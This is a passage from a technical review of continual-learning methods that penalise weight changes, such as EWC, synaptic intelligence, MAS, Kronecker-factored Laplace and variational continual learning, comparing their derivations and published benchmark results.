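A second evaluation avoids that problem. Wiest chose λ on separate validation data and rescaled every method's importances to the same average, so this evaluation is a much better test of relative importance. On ImageNet-R, with ten different class orders, IEWC reached 66.16% and observed-label EWC reached 64.16%, a difference of 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). EWC with sampled labels reached 64.77%, which is not clearly better than with observed labels. The evaluation didn't include EWC-DR.

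IEWC scored 56.92% on TRACE, no better than EWC's 57.03%. Training without any penalty scored 56.97%, so EWC didn't help either, and we can't use this test to tell which importances are better.

The ImageNet-R gain is the best evidence for either repair, but it has two weaknesses. The selected λ was 1, the highest value allowed, for EWC, IEWC and the sampled-label version, so all three might have done better with a stronger penalty. In a single validation run, raising τ from 1% to 100% of the median increased IEWC's accuracy by another 2.6 points. A larger τ restores some of the weighting that IEWC removes, so giving every example equal weight may not be best.

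IEWC has a clearer advantage over using the observed labels when some of those labels are wrong. When Wiest flipped 5% of the labels in a small two-class problem, the mislabelled examples supplied 78% of the total importance under EWC and 5% under IEWC. On CIFAR-100 with a quarter of the labels wrong, final accuracy was 27.7% for EWC, 46.0% for EWC-DR and 53.2% for IEWC. With correct labels, the three were much closer, at 56.2%, 59.3% and 59.8%. These experiments don't include the model Fisher, which is computed without the observed labels and should therefore be less sensitive to label noise.

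### Synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses

Two older methods measure importance without computing the Fisher. Synaptic intelligence (SI), from Zenke and colleagues, does this during training. At each step, it multiplies a weight's gradient by the distance the weight moves to estimate how much that movement reduced the loss. It sums these estimates over the task and divides the total by the squared distance between the weight's first and last values, plus a small constant.

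For a quadratic loss, this recovers the curvature. If the loss is ½h(w − ŵ)² and the weight starts at a distance d from the minimum, training lowers the loss by ½hd². Dividing by d² gives ½h, which is the right value because SI's penalty has no factor of ½ of its own.

Memory aware synapses (MAS), which Rahaf Aljundi and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures a weight's importance by how sensitive the network's output is to that weight. It computes the gradient of the output vector's squared length with respect to each weight and averages the gradient's absolute value over the examples, which requires no labels.

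The importance depends on what MAS treats as the output. Benzing notes that the MAS paper suggests the predicted probabilities, while its code seems to use the logits. With probabilities, the importance in the two-class case is just 0.019 at 99% confidence, so well-learned examples still count for little. Logits avoid this, but Liu and Chang point out that a class with a large negative logit then gets a high importance even though its probability is almost zero. They call this redundant protection.

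Benzing argues that SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher. SI does so because of an accidental bias. The same mini-batch supplies both the gradient and the step, so its random noise appears in both. If the true gradient is g and the noise is σ, the product of gradient and step under plain SGD is proportional to (g + σ)². This averages to g² plus the variance of the noise, which doesn't cancel. Under Adam, the step is also divided by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients. The sum then behaves roughly like v/√v = √v, and v approximates the Fisher.

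To test this, Benzing used a second, independent mini-batch to separate SI's noise from its true estimate of the loss reduction. He also ran the same networks with MAS, the Fisher and the square root of the Fisher. The table gives average accuracy.

| Importance | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, noise only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, noise removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
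| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

This is strong evidence against SI's original explanation. The noise part was five to six times larger than the rest, and SI did as well with the noise alone and worse without it. SI's importances also had a correlation of almost 1 with √v on permuted MNIST. The correlation was weaker on later CIFAR tasks, but it rose again when Benzing weakened the penalty, whose gradients disturb SI's calculation.

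The theory also correctly predicted that larger batches, which contain less noise, would hurt SI. With batches of 2,048, SI's accuracy fell to 96.2% on MNIST and 70.0% on CIFAR. Benzing's alternative, second-order synapses, uses √v directly. For large batches, he computed v from the difference between two independent batch gradients, which cancels the average gradient and leaves only the noise. This version kept its accuracy, at 97.1% on MNIST and 74.4% on CIFAR.

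The argument linking MAS to the square root of the Fisher is simpler. When a network is confident, MAS is roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient. If the gradients are Gaussian and mostly noise, that average is about 0.8 (√(2/π)) times their root mean square, which is the square root of the Fisher. The measured correlations between MAS and the square root of the Fisher were around 0.9 on permuted MNIST and about 1 on CIFAR.

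These results connect the three methods, but taking the square root changes a precision a lot. If one weight's gradients are ten times as large as another's, the Fisher makes it 100 times as important, while the square root makes it only ten times as important. At most one of these can match the posterior, and Benzing knows of no theoretical justification for the square root in this setting. Yet the accuracies are almost the same, so a wide range of importances apparently works on these two benchmarks. Good performance on them is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right importances. The similarity may not extend to other networks. In Wiest's ImageNet-R evaluation, MAS reached 46.0%, while EWC reached 64.2%.

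### Reusing Adam's squared gradients

Adam already stores v for every weight, so measuring importance could take almost no extra computation. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) use v directly in place of the Fisher. They found no earlier work that tested v as a substitute, although Benzing's method had used its square root.

The accumulator v averages squared mini-batch gradients over recent training steps. This adds a further approximation, because some of the gradients were computed at earlier weights instead of the final ones. With Adam's default constant of 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps (the paper gives 10,000, which doesn't follow from that constant).

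The table compares v, after rescaling, with the observed-label Fisher in the task-incremental setting.

| Importance | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-label Fisher | 99.59% | 94.55% | 75.96% |
| Adam's accumulator | 98.59% | 94.47% | 75.30% |
| No penalty | 95.93% | 78.17% | 61.82% |

In Li and colleagues' figures, the accumulator is slightly behind the Fisher in all three of these tests, although they describe it as slightly better. The accumulator did much worse on class-incremental permuted MNIST, with 29.64% against 48.25% for the Fisher and 46.73% for no penalty.

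The accumulator v also needs the right scale. Li and colleagues got the best results by multiplying v by the number of examples in the dataset, although they have no theoretical justification for this. By Benzing's formula, multiplying v by the batch size should recover the observed-label Fisher. With unscaled v and the λ that suited the Fisher, accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 was 61.53%, no better than with no penalty.

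Computing the Fisher for the whole Split CIFAR-100 sequence took 1,246 seconds, while loading and rescaling the accumulator v took less than one. Computing the exact Fisher on 500 examples per task also takes little time, so much of the saving is possible without the approximation. The accumulator is more useful when the old training data are no longer available, but it requires the optimiser's saved state, which developers don't usually release with a model.

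## Do more accurate posterior approximations forget less?

A diagonal penalty ignores interactions between weights, even with carefully computed importances. Richer approximations keep some of these interactions or fit the Gaussian differently. They reduce forgetting in some experiments, mostly when a small network learns many tasks, but network size, λ and access to old examples often matter more.

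### What a diagonal penalty discards

For example, a unit might compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two strongly correlated inputs, such as neighbouring pixels in a photograph. If each input has a mean square of 1, the inputs have a mean product of 0.9, and the noise variance is 1, then each training example contributes, on average, a precision matrix A with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off the diagonal.

The penalty for moving the weights by v is ½vᵀAv. A step of length 1 along (1, −1) raises one weight and lowers the other, so the effects on the output nearly cancel and the penalty is only 0.05. For a step of the same length along (1, 1), the penalty is 0.95. The diagonal approximation gives a penalty of 0.5 for both steps.

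Suppose the old weights are (0, 0) and the loss on task B is half the squared distance from some other point.

| Best weights for B | Penalty | Final weights | Rise in loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | Full | (0.91, −0.91) | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| (1, −1) | Diagonal | (0.50, −0.50) | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | Full | (0.34, 0.34) | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| (1, 1) | Diagonal | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.48 | 0.25 |

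The diagonal penalty blocks a weight change along (1, −1) even when B requires it and it would do almost no harm. When B requires a change along (1, 1), the diagonal penalty allows twice as much forgetting as the full penalty. No λ can correct both errors. With λ = 0.1, the diagonal penalty has the right strength along (1, −1) but is 19 times too weak along (1, 1). With λ = 1.9, it has the right strength along (1, 1) but is 19 times too strong along (1, −1).

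### Splitting a layer's curvature into two factors

Ritter and colleagues keep the interactions between weights in the same layer. A layer multiplies its inputs a by a weight matrix W to get the sums h = Wa. For a single example, the curvature that links two weights is the product of the two inputs they multiply, times the second derivative of the loss with respect to the two sums they feed into.

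The products of inputs form a matrix Q = aaᵀ, and the second derivatives form a matrix H. The layer's block of the Hessian is then the Kronecker product Q ⊗ H, which contains every entry of Q multiplied by every entry of H. In practice, Ritter and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian, so H becomes the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the sums.

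Over a whole dataset, the exact block is the average of these products, but the method uses the product of the two averages. This is correct only if the inputs and the output curvature are unrelated. Suppose an input is 1 in half the examples and 0 in the rest, and the output curvature is 1 only in the examples where the input is 0. The true curvature for that weight is zero, but the approximation gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

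The penalty can be computed without forming the large matrix. If ΔW is the change in the layer's weights since the old task, the penalty is half the sum of the products of matching entries in ΔW and HΔWQ. In the two-input example, H is 1 and Q is the matrix A, so a unit step along (1, −1) gives a penalty of 0.05, the same as with the full matrix.

A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so its full block has 100 million entries, while the two factors together have 20,000. Computing the factors after each task takes about as long as one extra pass through the data. The penalty also needs two matrix multiplications per layer at every training step, so its compute time grows with the cube of the layer's width, rather than the square as with a diagonal penalty.

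The method still ignores interactions between layers. In the earlier network with two weights in series, the true precision was 198 in one direction and 2 in the other. Each weight is its own layer, so the Kronecker method assigns both a precision of about 100, just as a diagonal approximation would.

Accumulating the curvature over tasks is also harder than it is with a diagonal, because sums of Kronecker products don't combine factor by factor:

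Q₁ ⊗ H₁ + Q₂ ⊗ H₂ ≠ (Q₁ + Q₂) ⊗ (H₁ + H₂)

For two identical tasks, the right-hand side is twice the left. Ritter and colleagues therefore store a pair of factors for every task, but use a single anchor. If memory must stay constant, they suggest a further approximation, adding the factors separately.

### Fifty permutations and five image datasets

Ritter and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of only 100 units each on 50 permutations of MNIST in sequence. With Kronecker-factored curvature, average accuracy over all 50 stayed above 90%, almost as high as for a network trained on all the data together. EWC and the diagonal version of their method did much worse. Switching from diagonal to Kronecker-factored curvature improved accuracy more than switching from separate anchors to a single one did.

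They also tried recomputing every old task's curvature at the current weights, which requires the old data. This made no significant difference, so at least on this benchmark, using outdated curvature is a smaller problem than ignoring interactions between weights.

Ritter and colleagues also varied λ, which multiplies each task's curvature. The Bayesian value is 1, and they treat a best value far from 1 as a sign that the approximation is poor. At λ = 1, the Kronecker and diagonal versions both learned the newest task well but gradually forgot the first. At λ = 100, the Kronecker version remembered the first task perfectly but had trouble learning new ones. Its best value was 3, where it did about equally well on the first and latest tasks. No λ gave the diagonal version such a balance. At all three values, the Kronecker version was more accurate on the first task, on the latest and on average,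 so a better choice of λ can't explain its advantage.

On a sequence of just two tasks, the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, tuning mattered more than the shape of the Gaussian. Earlier work had reported just over 50% accuracy for EWC, which is what a network would score if it had completely forgotten one of the tasks. Ritter and colleagues got far better results from the same diagonal penalty after searching values of λ up to a million and adjusting the learning rate to match. Replacing the diagonal with Kronecker factors gave only a small improvement.

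Ritter and colleagues' last experiment used five image datasets, with a separate output layer for each. The table shows their final accuracies on the first, fourth and fifth datasets and the average over all five.

| Method | MNIST (first) | SVHN (fourth) | CIFAR-10 (fifth) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 87.27% | 77.44% | 57.61% | 77.21% |
| EWC | 97.83% | 79.80% | 53.29% | 82.96% |
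| Single anchor, diagonal | 96.48% | 81.79% | 53.80% | 82.71% |
| Single anchor, Kronecker | 97.17% | 85.59% | 59.11% | 85.40% |

EWC retained slightly more accuracy on MNIST than the Kronecker version did. The Kronecker version gained mostly on the later datasets, and because CIFAR-10 came last, accuracy on it can't reflect forgetting. In this test, the more accurate posterior approximation mainly made new tasks easier to learn, as in the first half of the two-weight example.

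Kronecker factors are practical even for large models. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 17 million weights, the two factors have about 34 million entries in total, while the full block has 281 trillion. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) uses Kronecker factors for language models because the full Fisher is impractical. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) also uses them for weight matrices. It calls the one-weight-at-a-time view "often a suboptimal choice", but keeps the diagonal for parameters such as biases. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the diagonal to save computation and leaves Kronecker factors to future work.

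### A single direction for diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. It learns to do this by predicting the noise added to real images in varying amounts. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue that the network's Fisher matrix has one dominant direction, which a diagonal approximation misses almost completely.

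When the signal-to-noise ratio is low, the input is nearly all noise, so the best prediction is close to the input multiplied by a constant. The network's remaining error is roughly the same for every image. The gradients for different examples then point along nearly the same line and differ mainly in length. If every gradient is a multiple of one vector u, the average of their outer products is a multiple of uuᵀ, which has rank 1.

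The proof of this has a gap. It models the network as a linear map A whose target is γI, so the gradient for an input x is proportional to (A − γI)xxᵀ. The next line replaces the matrix xxᵀ with the number ‖x‖², which is valid only if x has one dimension. If every entry of A could vary freely, the gradients for different noisy inputs would be almost perpendicular. Real diffusion networks share weights across the image, so each gradient averages over many patches of noise, which may be why the gradients line up in practice.

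The measurements are better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on MNIST and computed 1,024 gradients at each of nine noise levels. The largest eigenvalue of the Fisher was typically ten to a hundred times the others, and the mean gradients at different noise levels pointed in similar directions. A diagonal approximation had a relative error of nearly 1 at every level, about as bad as replacing the whole matrix with zeros. In a variational autoencoder, the top direction accounted for only about half of the total, compared with about 99% in the diffusion model's late steps, so keeping only that direction may not suit other networks.

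The penalty for each old task is

(λ/2) c (μ · (w − ŵ))²

where μ is the mean gradient and c rescales it to match the size of the individual gradients. It takes no more storage than a diagonal, but it leaves the weights free in every direction perpendicular to μ. In the two-weight example, a rank-1 penalty would correctly charge 0.95 along (1, 1) and nothing along (1, −1), where the true cost is 0.05. An odd feature is that the mean gradient vanishes at an exact minimum, so μ depends on where training happened to stop.

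Wang and colleagues combine the penalty with a form of replay called generative distillation. A frozen copy of the previous model generates images of the old classes, and the new model learns to match the copy's noise predictions on them. The researchers split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into five tasks each, and 32 × 32 ImageNet images into 20 tasks of 50 classes. The table gives the final Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The number in brackets is forgetting, the average rise in a task's FID after the model learned that task.

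| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or replay | 102.6 (93.7) | 115.4 (72.5) | 265.9 (67.9) |
| Diagonal | 62.2 (51.1) | 128.6 (74.4) | 86.1 (34.2) |
| Rank-1 | 65.2 (58.3) | 120.0 (77.4) | 74.3 (41.3) |
| Replay | 10.1 (2.3) | 61.2 (16.6) | 69.0 (46.2) |
| Replay and diagonal | 14.3 (5.2) | 72.6 (17.9) | 73.8 (25.8) |
| Replay and rank-1 | 7.6 (0.6) | 50.5 (7.4) | 48.5 (15.2) |
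| All data together | 2.6 | 23.3 | 11.7 |

Without replay, the model forgets at least as much with the rank-1 penalty as with the diagonal one on all three datasets, even though the rank-1 penalty approximates the Fisher far better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks' solutions end up in separate regions of weight space, where no penalty around the old solution can help, and that replay brings these regions together. Adding the rank-1 penalty to replay clearly improves the results, while adding the diagonal penalty makes the images worse.

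Every run with a penalty used the same weight, λ = 15,000, which weakens the comparison. A diagonal penalty resists movement in every direction, so it may need a smaller λ, and its poor results alongside replay may be partly because it was too strong. The results at higher ranks also fit the theory poorly. Keeping two to five directions should describe the Fisher at least as well as keeping one, yet on CIFAR-10 forgetting rose from 7.4 with one direction to between 12.6 and 17.7 with more. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the iterative method used to find the extra directions, which may not have converged.

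### Fitting the Gaussian to the whole distribution

Variational continual learning (VCL), which Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper of that name, doesn't use the curvature at a single point. It trains a Gaussian q over the weights directly, adjusting a mean and a variance for each weight to minimise

average of −log p(D | w) over q + KL(q ‖ q_old)

The first term is the loss on the new task, averaged over networks drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from the Gaussian fitted after the previous task. For one weight whose mean and precision change from m₀ and h₀ to m and h, it equals

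½[h₀(m − m₀)² + h₀/h − 1 − log(h₀/h)]

The part with the means is the same quadratic penalty as in the Laplace approach. The rest restrains changes in the width.

For the earlier coin, the variational Gaussian has mean 0.94 and standard deviation 0.58, closer to the exact posterior's 0.94 and 0.59 than the Laplace approximation's 0.90 and 0.57. The variational Gaussian averages over the skewed posterior rather than relying on the slope and curvature at the peak. It can also detect a loss that is flat at the trained weights but steep a short distance away, as with a hidden unit that is switched off.

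VCL doesn't capture interactions between weights, though, because q is usually diagonal. Nguyen and colleagues point out that for linear regression, where the posterior is exactly Gaussian, diagonal VCL and diagonal Laplace give the same approximation. In the two-weight example, both assign each weight a variance of 1, but the true marginal variance is 5.3.

*Generalized Variational Continual Learning* (Loo, Swaroop and Turner, 2020) connects the two approaches by multiplying the divergence by a number β. At β = 1 the method is VCL, and the fitted precision reflects the loss's curvature averaged over the width of q. As β shrinks towards zero, q narrows to a point and the method becomes online EWC. So β sets the distance over which the method measures curvature. Loo and colleagues used values between 0.05 and 0.2.

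Their derivation gives λ = 1 for tasks of equal size, but they report that online EWC usually works best with values from 10 to 1,000. They therefore added a λ to their own method and interpreted it as a version of the cold posterior effect. Nguyen and colleagues had claimed that one advantage of VCL was having no such parameter to tune.

VCL is also slow to train, because it has twice as many parameters to train as an ordinary network and sampling the weights makes the gradients noisy. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) used 800 passes through the data for each permutation of MNIST and notes that progress can seem to stop when it is only very slow.

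VCL also tends to turn units off. Setting a unit's outgoing weights to zero removes its effect on the output, so its incoming weights can return to the prior, which lowers the divergence. On Split MNIST, only one of the 200 hidden units was active for each of the five tasks. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* describes this as efficient because it leaves the other units free for later tasks. Loo and colleagues, however, found that the bias of such a unit often settles at a negative value with a small variance, which keeps the unit off in all later tasks. They give each task its own scale and shift for every unit, so that a unit can be off for one task and active again for another.

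### How much did stored examples help VCL?

Nguyen and colleagues tested VCL both alone and with a coreset, a small set of stored examples from each task. VCL leaves these examples out of its normal updates and trains on them just before testing. The table compares methods on ten permutations of MNIST, using results from several papers with different training schedules. The figure for Kronecker factors is an estimate from a graph.

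| Method | Units per hidden layer | Stored examples per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Laplace | 100 | 0 | 82% |
| EWC | 100 | 0 | 84% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 100 | 0 | 86% |
| VCL, 100 passes | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| VCL, 100 passes | 100 | 200 | 93% |
| VCL, 100 passes | 100 | 5,000 | 95.5% |
| VCL, 800 passes | 100 | 0 | 93% |
| VCL, 800 passes | 100 | 200 | 94.6% |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 100 | 0 | 96% |
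| EWC | 2,000 | 0 | 97% |

Most of VCL's success on this benchmark came without stored examples. VCL alone beat EWC by six points, and storing 200 examples per task added three more. Longer training added as much as those examples did. Nguyen and colleagues also found that training on the stored examples alone worked poorly.

VCL's lead over EWC is even larger on Split MNIST, at 97.0% without stored examples against 63.1%, but this gap reflects the EWC baseline more than the quality of the variational posterior. The EWC score is suspiciously low, given that van de Ven's network scored 99% with EWC and 85% with no penalty at all. Synaptic intelligence, which does not fit a posterior, scored 98.9% in Nguyen and colleagues' own comparison.

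In both versions of Split MNIST, the network had a separate output layer for each task, which helps it retain old tasks. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) tested VCL with one output layer shared by all tasks, and it retained old tasks barely better than plain SGD. Stored examples matter much more in the class-incremental setting, where VCL scored 33% on Split MNIST without them and 53% with 200 per task, though the second figure varied greatly between runs.

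### Would a nearly exact posterior be enough?

If VCL fails with a shared output layer because its Gaussian is too crude, a much more accurate approximation should fix the problem. Kessler and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that draws weights from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. They used a network with only ten hidden units and five tasks, each of which was to separate two classes of points in a plane. After each task, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task.

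The network classified every test point correctly when it trained on all five tasks together, so it had enough capacity. When it learned them in sequence, it forgot earlier tasks. It did no better than VCL with a single diagonal Gaussian, and clearly worse than VCL with a separate output layer for each task.

Exact Bayesian updating would match training on all the tasks together, which gave no errors, so this result doesn't show that exact updating forgets. Kessler and colleagues trace the failure to the mixture, which reproduced the samples well enough to solve the current task but gave too little probability to weights that later tasks needed. Those weights can be rare under the old posterior, so a sample may contain hardly any of them. An approximation can therefore be accurate across almost all of the old posterior's probability mass and still be wrong for the weights the next task needs.

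Exact updating can't help if the model can't represent both tasks, as in the earlier one-weight network. Kessler and colleagues show that unequal amounts of data make the forgetting worse. In their similar example, the data are centred on −1 in the first task and on 1 in the second. After 20 examples of the first task and 200 of the second, the exact posterior is centred at about 0.8.

The best evidence that a better posterior approximation improves retention is still the 50-permutation experiment, where Kronecker factors beat a diagonal at every λ shown. That experiment used a small network with little spare capacity, so wasting any of it hurt performance. With ten permutations, replacing EWC's diagonal with Kronecker factors gained about 12 points in a small network, but giving EWC 2,000 units per layer gained 13.

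Even the Kronecker method has to store a new set of factors for every task. In the network with 100 units per layer, the factors for one permutation contain about 650,000 numbers, as many as the pixels of over 800 digit images. None of these experiments gives every method the same storage, training time and range of λ. On present evidence, a more accurate posterior approximation is worth using when a network must fit many compatible tasks into limited space. A better λ is likely to help more when the penalty is poorly tuned, and old examples or good imitations of them are likely to help more when the network must tell apart classes from different tasks.

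## Where do these penalties work, and where do they fail?

A penalty on the weights works well when the network knows at test time which task it faces. It fails almost completely when a network with no useful pre-training has to tell apart classes it learned in different tasks. Results for pre-trained models fall in between. A penalty can reduce forgetting in them, but in the one direct test on a language model's safety training, using a few hundred stored examples worked much better.

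### The same penalty in three settings

Van de Ven and colleagues compared EWC with other methods in all three settings. They used similar networks and training for each method and chose λ by grid search. The table gives final accuracy on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of photographs into ten tasks. Replay stores 100 images per class and mixes them into later training. Learning without forgetting (LwF) stores no images and trains the network to keep its old outputs on the new task's images. "Separate networks" splits roughly the same number of weights into one small network per task.

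| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR, task | CIFAR, domain | CIFAR, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.32% | 60.13% | 19.89% | 61.43% | 18.42% | 7.71% |
| EWC | 99.06% | 63.03% | 20.64% | 76.34% | 21.65% | 8.24% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.20% | 66.94% | 21.20% | 74.84% | 22.58% | 8.10% |
| LwF | 99.60% | 71.18% | 21.89% | 78.59% | 29.45% | 25.57% |
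| Replay | 98.98% | 93.75% | 88.79% | 76.43% | 39.00% | 37.57% |
| Separate networks | 99.57% | – | – | 76.83% | – | – |
| All data together | 99.67% | 98.59% | 98.17% | 78.78% | 46.85% | 49.78% |

On Split CIFAR-100, EWC closes 86% of the gap between no protection and training on all the data together in the task-incremental setting, 11% in the domain-incremental setting and 1% in the class-incremental setting. Replay closes 86%, 72% and 71%, respectively.

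Even EWC's success in the task-incremental setting is modest, because training a separate small network for each task works slightly better and can't cause forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that methods that share weights between tasks should beat this baseline, since they should gain something from the sharing.

Replay outperforms EWC on Split MNIST while storing fewer numbers. A thousand stored digits contain 784,000 pixel values, whereas even a single merged EWC penalty needs about 957,000 numbers, because it stores an anchor and an importance for each of the network's roughly 478,000 weights. The comparison is less fair to EWC on Split CIFAR-100, where replay's 100 images per class are a fifth of the training data.

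### Why the network confuses old classes with new ones

*Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Stoian and Filliat, 2019) gives an example in which a network learns to tell white cats from black cats, and then white dogs from black dogs. The network gains the outputs for dogs when the second task starts. The loss on the first task depends only on the two cat outputs, so its slope with respect to the dog outputs is zero, whatever the weights are.

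Even an exact copy of that loss, with no Gaussian, Fisher or diagonal approximation, would separate white cats from black cats but wouldn't prevent a dog output from exceeding both cat outputs on a picture of a cat. Neither would the loss on the second task, because that task's data contain no cats.

A small numerical example from the same paper shows the failure. A linear classifier scores each class by multiplying a two-number input by that class's weights, then picks the class with the highest score. The first task has classes 0 and 1, with weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The second task adds classes 2 and 3, with weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3), and leaves the old weights unchanged.

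| Input | True class | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

The classifier gets every input right if it knows the task and compares only two scores, but gets every input wrong if it has to compare all four. Lesort and colleagues point out only the first of these errors. Training the new classes against the old outputs as well would correct the last two rows, but correcting the first two requires old inputs, which are no longer available.

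This argument doesn't cover every class-incremental experiment. In Van de Ven and colleagues' main comparison, the network had outputs for all the classes from the start, so the loss on the first two digits pushed down the other eight outputs on images of those digits. Adding the exact old losses to the current one would give the same objective as training on all the data together, which reached 98.17% accuracy. EWC's 20.64% must therefore come from its approximation of the old losses.

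Much of this comes from the Fisher. On old images, the network gives unseen classes almost no probability, so the Fisher is small for changes in those classes' outputs. The penalty therefore hardly resists a later rise in them, even one large enough to make the network misclassify those images. This is why EWC-DR can help in this setting.

Van de Ven and colleagues found little difference in performance between keeping all outputs active and activating only those for classes seen so far. A better approximation could in principle solve the problem if all outputs are active from the start, but if outputs are added later, the learner needs another way to compare the classes, such as replay or a separate model of what each class looks like.

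### When the joint solution is far from the anchor

A penalty also relies on some solution for all the tasks lying near the old weights. Suppose the loss on task A is (w² − 1)², which is zero at both 1 and −1, and the loss on task B is ½(w + 1)², which is zero only at −1. If training on A ends at 1, where the curvature is 8, the Laplace penalty is 4(w − 1)². Training on B with this penalty ends at 0.78, where the loss on B is still 1.58, because the penalty keeps the weight near 1 and prevents it from reaching −1, which solves both tasks.

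Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected large networks to have a joint solution nearby, but whether they do seems to depend on the tasks. In *NORACL*, Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer and an EWC penalty on three domain-incremental benchmarks: Permuted MNIST with ten tasks, and Rotated MNIST and Binary Split MNIST with five each. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a further 20° for each task, and Binary Split MNIST uses the same two outputs for every pair of digits.

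| Weights in the network | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Binary Split MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,700 | 44.0% | 56.3% | 71.6% |
| 25,400 | 60.3% | 63.7% | 72.8% |
| 50,800 | 76.0% | 73.6% | 70.0% |

Quadrupling the number of weights makes a huge difference on Permuted MNIST and none on Binary Split MNIST. The penalty doesn't lead to a good solution on the split problem, although one exists. Van de Ven and colleagues' larger network reached 98.59% on a very similar version when it trained on all the pairs together. In Permuted MNIST, different permutations need mostly different weights in the first layer, so a larger network has room for them near the anchor. In the split problem, pairs of digits share the same strokes, so a later pair probably has to change features that an earlier pair also uses.

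A penalty may also preserve the training loss without preserving everything users care about. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, trained a model to reconstruct brain scans and adapted it to four clinical domains in turn, ending with tumours. The model forgot more with EWC than with no protection when measured by PSNR, a measure of voxel accuracy (10.20 dB against 5.93 dB). EWC's final average structural similarity, which the training loss used directly, was slightly better, at 0.835 against 0.829. EWC calculates each weight's importance from the loss, so it may have let the weights change in ways that altered voxel intensities.

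### Fixed networks and long sequences

As tasks accumulate, the penalty leaves less room to learn new ones. Raghunathan and colleagues work this out for the random patterns that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used, following the original derivation. Their network has M hidden units with fixed random input weights, and only the output weights w learn. Each task is one pattern, with hidden activity x of length 1 and target y.

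Each pattern contributes an average importance of 1/M to every output weight, so after t patterns the total is t/M. For the next pattern, EWC minimises

½(w · x − y)² + ½(t/M)‖w − w_old‖²

Setting the slope to zero gives

w = w_old + (y − w_old · x)x / (1 + t/M)

The network therefore corrects a fraction M/(M + t) of its error on the new pattern. With 1,000 hidden units, it corrects 91% of the error after 100 patterns, 50% after 1,000 and 10% after 9,000. Once t is much larger than M, the fraction falls in proportion to 1/t, which is a power law.

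Some of this loss is avoidable. The first t patterns constrain at most t directions in weight space. If t is below M, a penalty with the full precision matrix would leave the other directions free, and the network could usually learn a new pattern exactly without changing its old answers. A diagonal penalty spreads the same constraints evenly over every direction. With this penalty, a network with 1,000 units that has learned 500 patterns can correct only 67% of its error on the next one. Beyond M patterns, no penalty can make the weights fit all the random targets.

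Ritter and colleagues' experiment on 50 permutations fits this account, because Kronecker factors did much better there than a diagonal.

Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy, NORACL, adds neurons to a layer when its units already produce nearly independent signals and most of its weights are important for the current task compared with past levels. The new weights start with zero importance, so they can change without penalty. On ten permutations, the growing network reached 79.9% with about 47,600 weights, while the fixed network reached 76.0% with 50,800.

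The experiments then continued to 50 permutations, starting with two hidden layers of 32 units. The growing network ended at about 48%, which is poor in absolute terms but better than a fixed network that had roughly its final size from the start. The power law can't fully explain the decline in the fixed networks, because these experiments used a moving average of the Fisher, which doesn't keep growing with the number of tasks as the sum in the derivation does.

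### From weight decay to an anchor at the pre-trained weights

When training starts from a pre-trained model, zero is no longer a sensible guess for the weights. The simplest correction is to centre the Gaussian prior on the pre-trained weights instead. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine recommended this for fine-tuning in 2018 and called it L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". It is the most direct extension of weight decay, since it has the same form and still needs only one precision for all the weights.

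EWC would replace that single precision with importances computed from the pre-training data. But Li and colleagues point out in their work on Adam's accumulator that developers often release models without these data.

Many people now fine-tune with LoRA, in which the change to each frozen matrix is a product AB of two thin matrices. Ordinary weight decay on A and B pulls this change towards zero, and so pulls the model towards its pre-trained weights. For a single weight with change δ = ab, the smallest value of the penalty (c/2)(a² + b²) is c|δ|, so an L2 penalty on the factors acts as an L1 penalty on the change. This corresponds to a Laplace prior centred on the pre-trained weight, rather than a Gaussian one.

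### EWC on a shared adapter

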